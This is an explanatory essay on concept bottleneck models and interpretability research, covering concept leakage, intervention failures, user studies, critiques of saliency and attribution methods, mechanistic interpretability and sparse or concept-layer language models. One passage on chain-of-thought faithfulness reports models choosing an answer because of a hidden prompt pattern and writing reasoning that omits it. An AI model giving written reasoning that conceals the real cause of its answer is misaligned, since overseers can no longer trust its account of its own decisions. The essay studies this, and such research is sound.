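Leakage can occur even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a CBM to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every image, so the model should have done no better than chance, but it scored 69%.

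The concept encoder had never seen the odd-or-even labels, but it output probabilities, and it might give a nine a slightly higher probability of being a four than it gives a zero. These small differences show roughly where an image lies among the others, and the label predictor learned to use them. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 would remove the differences in this case, although Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about the data.

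Training the encoder and the label predictor together makes the problem worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, built models that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from a single concept. As a benchmark, they gave a predictor the true value of the same concept. The jointly trained CBMs had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 on the grading scale, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the benchmark. A model that used only the concept shouldn't beat one given the concept's true value, so the CBMs must have been passing other information through the concept score.

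When the researchers trained the two parts independently, the errors stayed close to the benchmark's. A label predictor trained on true labels of 0 and 1 can't learn to use the extra information in values between them. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that only independent training may work as intended. This matters for Barbiero's case because the SIM paper's language models used the same safeguard.

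Independent training doesn't guarantee that the encoder looks at the right thing, though. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to see which pixels influenced the "wing pattern" concept, and under both kinds of training the maps covered the whole bird. They admit that such maps may be poorly suited to the job. (The maps are also a post-hoc method of the kind that Barbiero distrusts.)

A more direct test is to hide part of the picture. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out the part of the bird that a concept describes, then an unrelated part, and measured how much the concept's score changed. For a standard CBM, the score changed by 0.113 on average when the relevant part was hidden and by 0.107 when the unrelated part was hidden. With the tail hidden, the model could still infer the tail's colour from the head and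 body.

In the bird dataset, all the training photographs of a species carry the same concept labels, so a network can recognise the species and infer the tail's features from that. Concept accuracy will then be high on ordinary birds, but the score is least reliable for a bird with an unusual tail, when a user would most want to know what the model had detected. Raman and colleagues found that more varied combinations of concepts in the training data made predictors less sensitive to irrelevant changes, but the problem persisted even when the concepts were independent. On artificial images of triangles and squares, their deepest networks had perfect accuracy, yet deliberate changes elsewhere in the picture could completely reverse a concept's score.

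Developers often can't afford human labels, so they use labels from AI models instead. Raman and colleagues tested one such model, a "label-free" CBM, on the birds. Hiding the relevant part changed the model's scores by 0.053, while hiding an irrelevant part changed them by 0.052. The SIM paper's redness test raised the same doubt about vision-language models. The paper's remedy is to learn a concept from examples that a user has ranked, which still requires a person.

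### When corrections fail

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that CBMs in general have the same flaw as concept embeddings, which is that training doesn't stop a concept's representation from holding other information. In the worst case, the representation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

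They measured how much each model's representation reveals about properties missing from its concept list. In one dataset the task was to name an object's shape, and the missing property was its horizontal position. A CBM's representation removed 28% of the uncertainty about that position, beyond what the concept labels reveal. The figure was 35% for an opaque network and 43% for concept embeddings, so on this measure the embeddings leaked more than a network with no concepts.

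To remove leakage, Almudévar and colleagues penalise any part of a concept's representation that the concept label can't predict. At its strictest, the penalty removed the leakage completely, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On the bird dataset, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%, though some leakage remained. They argue that the drop isn't a fault, because it shows how much the earlier accuracy depended on information outside the concepts. That is a fair explanation, but few developers would deploy a model with 24.9% accuracy.

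Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. In experiments, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of a concept bottleneck model (CBM). A correction overwrites both the concept's score and the extra information hidden in it, and the label predictor had learned to rely on both.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero's frequent co-author, nonetheless defends leakage, arguing in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs another source of information. Leakage is "benign" if it supplies what the concepts lack while each concept stays in a known place where a person can change it. To encourage benign leakage, training also penalizes wrong answers the model gives when all the concepts are set to their true values.

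The main example is a hybrid concept bottleneck model (CBM) that classifies bird species using 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled neurons. It reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without leakage, and it responded well to corrections. For a given species, about 4.3 of the hybrid model's five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the CBM without leakage, compared with about 4.5 between two runs of the CBM without leakage.

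These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they are less convincing on interpretability. The five largest weights show little about what the 500 unlabelled neurons contribute together, and the 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that they contribute a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a CBM without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But the path from such a model's concepts to its answer can be explained completely, even if the answer is wrong and the concepts can't explain the correct label. Another of the paper's experiments weakens the case further, because the same penalty made an otherwise opaque network respond to corrections without being trained to predict the concepts. This strengthens Debot and Marra's warning about relying on this test.

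Concept embeddings avoid one of these failures, because a correction swaps one vector for another and the extra information survives. But this becomes a weakness on unfamiliar inputs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues added black and white specks to test images. Even after they corrected every concept, concept embeddings did much worse on the noisy images than on clean ones, while a plain CBM was equally accurate on both. In the embedding model, the vector that a correction selects still comes from the noisy image, a problem the researchers call *leakage poisoning*.

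Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a residual computed from the image. For the "present" vector of a concept,

$$c^+ = \bar{c}^{\,+} + (1 - H(p))\,r^+(x),$$

where $\bar{c}^{\,+}$ is the fixed part, $r^+(x)$ is the residual and $H(p)$ is the uncertainty of the predicted concept score in bits. At $p = 0.99$ the uncertainty is 0.08, so the model keeps 92% of the residual. At $p = 0.5$ it is 1, and the residual vanishes. Noise tends to make concept predictions less certain, which shuts off the residual when it is least trustworthy.

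After interventions on noisy images, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than concept embeddings, with the largest gain on an animal dataset that kept only a tenth of its concepts. On clean images, its accuracy was within about 2.5 points of theirs. Without interventions, noise still harmed it badly. On a bird dataset with a quarter of its concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels cut MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, while concept embeddings fell to 24.1%. The remedy also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong, so a confident mistake leaves the residual on. And if the noise is so heavy that the expert can't recognise a concept either, the expert can't correct it.

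### Do concepts help people make decisions?

In most of these experiments, a program, not a person, replaced the predicted concepts with the correct labels. Real users have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 participants. One group judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Participants either worked alone, saw only the model's answer, saw the answer with its concepts, or saw both and could change the concepts to update the answer. Each person judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight.

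On the emails, people working alone were 76% accurate. They reached 81% with the model's answer and 83% with the concepts, whether or not they could change the concepts. The differences between the three kinds of help weren't statistically significant. Copying the model's answer every time would have scored 80%.

On emails the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. Judging from the overall figures, both groups were right about 87% of the time on the other emails, so nearly all the benefit came from catching the model's mistakes. This is what we would expect from Barbiero's argument, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

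Across the two studies, Bogani and colleagues found that showing concepts helped people more than showing only the model's answer, but only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively interacted with the model. The emails had vague concepts such as "operational tone", while the sparrows had visible ones such as "striped chest". The researchers also warn that wrongly detected concepts may reduce users' trust in the model.

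The researchers gave participants only six concepts, to limit mental effort. They cited a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues which suggests that people may find models with many concepts impractical. The models in the previous section used up to 623 concepts. A user can't check that many one by one, so a practical system would have to pick the few most worth checking for each decision.

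## How the approach compares with post-hoc and mechanistic interpretability

Barbiero's first premise is that an explanation fitted after training may not describe the computation behind an answer. The support for this comes largely from other people's work. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (the 2018 preprint of her 2019 article), Rudin pointed out that if an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, nobody would need the original model. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

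Even a surrogate that reproduces nearly all of a model's scores can name a factor that the model never uses. Journalists at ProPublica, for example, fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. They found that race helped to predict the scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

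Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too broad, though, because it applies only to explanations meant to substitute for the whole model. The answer to a narrower question, such as whether a person's score would change if they were a year older, can be exactly right.

### Testing the explanations

Saliency maps are pictures that score each pixel by its influence on a model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

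Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same as the researchers randomized the weights. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

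Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had skewed the results. If a picture contains only a digit, the map for a random network may highlight that digit, which is also the correct answer. They built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so the original failures don't prove that the method ignores the model. But Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should use a map that ignores the model, and they warned that passing the test may not mean much.

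A mathematical result covers a wider class of methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are *complete*, which means that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

They also required the methods to be *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, meet both conditions.

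For example, suppose a loan model whose only feature is income outputs 0.6 for an applicant and would output 0.2 at the baseline income. Completeness then requires income's attribution score to be 0.4, whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the model's output. An applicant who took the positive score as advice to earn more could therefore lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens generally. Take any two ways a model might behave near an input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, some models behave in the first way and others in the second, yet all receive the same score. For any test that uses only the score, the guaranteed rates of recognising each behaviour satisfy

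$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

which a coin flip also achieves.

This is a worst-case result, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at determining whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying features the model was sensitive to. Simpler methods such as gradients could do better on tabular data, but every method was about as good as chance on images.

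None of this supports Barbiero's remedy in particular. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with the relevant feature changed. This method is also post-hoc, and it works on an opaque model. Such tests are more useful on a concept model, because a person can ask what happens if the concept "round" changes, whereas people rarely want to know the effect of changing one pixel.

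*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. If income and credit limit rise together, one good model may rely mostly on income and an equally good one on credit limit. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking must either reverse or leave the pair unranked. The weights of a linear concept bottleneck model are faithful to that model, but retraining can also reverse their order when concepts are correlated.

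### Where Barbiero and Rudin part ways

Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, but for a different reason. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features. In a project predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and reading the models helped her team find errors in the data. In AIhub's August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she explains that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support a complex model, so a simple one does as well.

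That argument doesn't help with predicting the next word of a story, where the plain CBM did far worse than the opaque model. For that task, Barbiero and his co-authors rely on a residual instead.

The SIM paper also criticises Rudin for treating sparsity, the use of few features or rules, as a central principle. Barbiero and colleagues regard it as one constraint among many. But they support this with Rudin's remark that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others, so their views are closer than the criticism suggests.

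They disagree more seriously about the residual. Rudin considers any function too complicated for a person to understand a black box, and by that standard the SIM language model is a black box whenever its residual is on. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can check the output, as when software outlines organs on a scan. Her argument seems to imply that only the model's concept-only part could be used for a parole decision. She also told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability means for them, although the SIM paper had proposed an answer two months earlier.

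### Does a chain of thought explain the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Barbiero and colleagues tested whether this reasoning explains the answer in Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model. They used their gradient measure of dependence on concepts, with the chain of thought in place of the concepts. The scores were consistently above 0.8, where 0 means that every small change affecting the prediction also affects the chain of thought and 1 means that none does. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought explanations are not interpretable.

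The measure doesn't quite capture whether the answer depends on the explanation. For example, a model might detect that a fruit is red, then use this to write the explanation and, separately, to choose the answer. Every change that affects the answer also affects the explanation, so the score is 0, even though deleting the explanation would not change the answer.

High scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect by chance. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, an explanation that responds along 100 random directions would score about 0.9 against an unrelated prediction. Barbiero and colleagues report no such baseline with their scores.

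Earlier work that they cite shows more directly that a chain of thought can leave out a real cause of the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". Models then tended to choose "A" on new questions and justified the choice in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. The Qwen2.5 result supports the same conclusion, but neither study shows that written reasoning plays no part in producing answers. A model could rely partly on its written reasoning and still violate the SIM's condition, which requires the answer to depend on nothing else.

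### The verdict on mechanistic interpretability

Barbiero and colleagues sum up mechanistic interpretability as "full expressivity without interpretability guarantees". It doesn't reduce accuracy, because researchers study the trained model as it is. But when they discover features without human labels, someone has to match those features to human concepts, and repeat this for each new version of the model. A circuit, a set of connected components that carries out some behaviour, describes only part of the computation and doesn't prevent the model's output from depending on anything else in its activations. Barbiero and colleagues add that steering models through the discovered features has had limited success, and that forcing predictions through them lowers accuracy.

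These are fair descriptions, but the paper's comparison table counts them as failures. It marks nearly every mechanistic method as failing all three symmetries, though a few that use human labels get partial credit on the first. These methods are meant for investigating a network, so they shouldn't be faulted for not restricting what it does. The table is also very strict. It fails optimal sparse decision trees, which Rudin helped to develop, on all three symmetries because they assume that their inputs are meaningful concepts without ensuring it. That assumption is harmless when the inputs are a person's age and number of past crimes.

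Mechanistic methods can also be applied to the powerful models that people already use. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *attribution graphs*, which trace how features influence one another as a language model responds to a prompt. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". Replacing those features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is much like a concept intervention, except that the model wasn't designed to allow one.

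Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also come from a substitute for parts of the model, so a circuit may partly reflect the substitute. The Dallas experiment guards against this by changing the original model, but only for one behaviour.

Some mechanistic researchers have lowered their aims. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 for a "pragmatic" approach that judges methods by whether they help to solve problems on the way to safe AI, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They concede part of Barbiero's criticism but also offer a different standard, under which a method that detects a dangerous behaviour is worth having even if it guarantees nothing about the rest of the model. Barbiero and colleagues reply that the pragmatic approach doesn't explain how to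 design a model.

Studying a trained network can also reveal concepts that people lack. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then solved more positions of the same kind than they had before. They couldn't have learned these concepts from a model restricted to a list of concepts people already had.

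### Building readable models at scale

The largest test of Barbiero's side of the argument is a language model with eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which Guide Labs announced in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The company is run by Julius Adebayo, who led the saliency-map tests, and it offers the model as an alternative to reverse engineering. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo writes that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems people can reliably steer.

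Steerling has a concept layer just before its output. The layer contains about 33,000 supervised concepts, which an automated pipeline extracted from millions of documents, and about 101,000 unsupervised ones, plus a residual. Because the layer adds up their contributions, a user can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to any generated token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

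*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report from June, puts Steerling within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because the other models had more training, this comparison can't isolate how much interpretability reduces performance. The company measured that effect better by training models with and without the concept layer across three orders of magnitude of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

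This supports Barbiero's third premise more strongly than the small language models in the SIM paper do. But as with those models, the accuracy doesn't come from the named concepts alone. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model learned without labels, including British spelling and the word "you" across six languages. So people can also make discoveries in a concept model, but they have to look for them after training, much as mechanistic researchers do.

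Barbiero and colleagues measured how many of the supervised concepts Steerling's predictions depend on. With about 500 of them, or 1.5%, the violation score fell below 0.1. This shows that a few hundred concepts account for most of the supervised part's contribution to the predictions. They left the unsupervised concepts out of the calculation, so the result doesn't measure how much of the full model's prediction passes through those.

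Five hundred is still far too many for a person to check. When the authors kept only the 16 most active concepts, the remaining computation depended on exactly those 16, but predictions got worse, and they don't recommend using the model that way. (Their scores in this test follow the square root of the formula they give. If the chain-of-thought scores do too, 0.8 means that 64% of the prediction's response lay outside the explanation, not 80%.)

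Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself simpler, without choosing any concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The team then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on 20 simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

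One circuit determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure is better evidence of understanding than a clear diagram, and few of the concept-model experiments include a comparable test.

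The SIM paper objects that sparse weights constrain how a model computes but not what its parts mean. That is true, and Gao and colleagues needed about a day of researcher time to interpret each circuit. The later *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that interpretation may take less work. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

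Lost capability and inefficient training are bigger obstacles. Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser without changing its size made it less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be an artefact of design, but nobody has yet found a design that removes it for this kind of interpretability.

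### Converting a model that already exists

Developers can add concepts to a trained opaque model instead of explaining it as it is or training a new one. The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues keeps the trained network, computes concept scores from its internal representation, and fits a new label predictor to those scores, with an optional residual. In 2024 Gabriele Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues proposed AnyCBMs, which insert a concept layer into a trained network so that developers don't have to train a concept model from scratch.

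*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way to intervene on an opaque network without replacing any of it. A small model, called a probe, learns to predict concepts from the output of one of the network's layers. When a user corrects a concept, the method looks for the smallest change to that output that makes the probe predict the corrected value, then runs the rest of the network on the changed output. The correction works only if the network uses the same information as the probe. It may not, so the method includes further training to make the network respond more strongly to corrections.

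Methods that add concepts to an already trained opaque model are called "post-hoc", but they are not explanations in the sense that Barbiero criticises, because they change how the model reaches its answer. They weaken his conclusion that developers should build interpretability in from the start, since a hospital with a good opaque model could add concepts to it later. The modified model would still lack whatever the original network had failed to learn, though, and its concept scores could still leak information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent.

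In the SIM paper, Moondream2 was the vision-language model that made the most mistakes about which of two digits was redder. It ranked them perfectly, without retraining, once each image was matched to the most similar of a set of examples already ordered by redness. The part of the network that processes images had represented the shades correctly all along, and this finding came from examining the internal representations of a trained opaque model.
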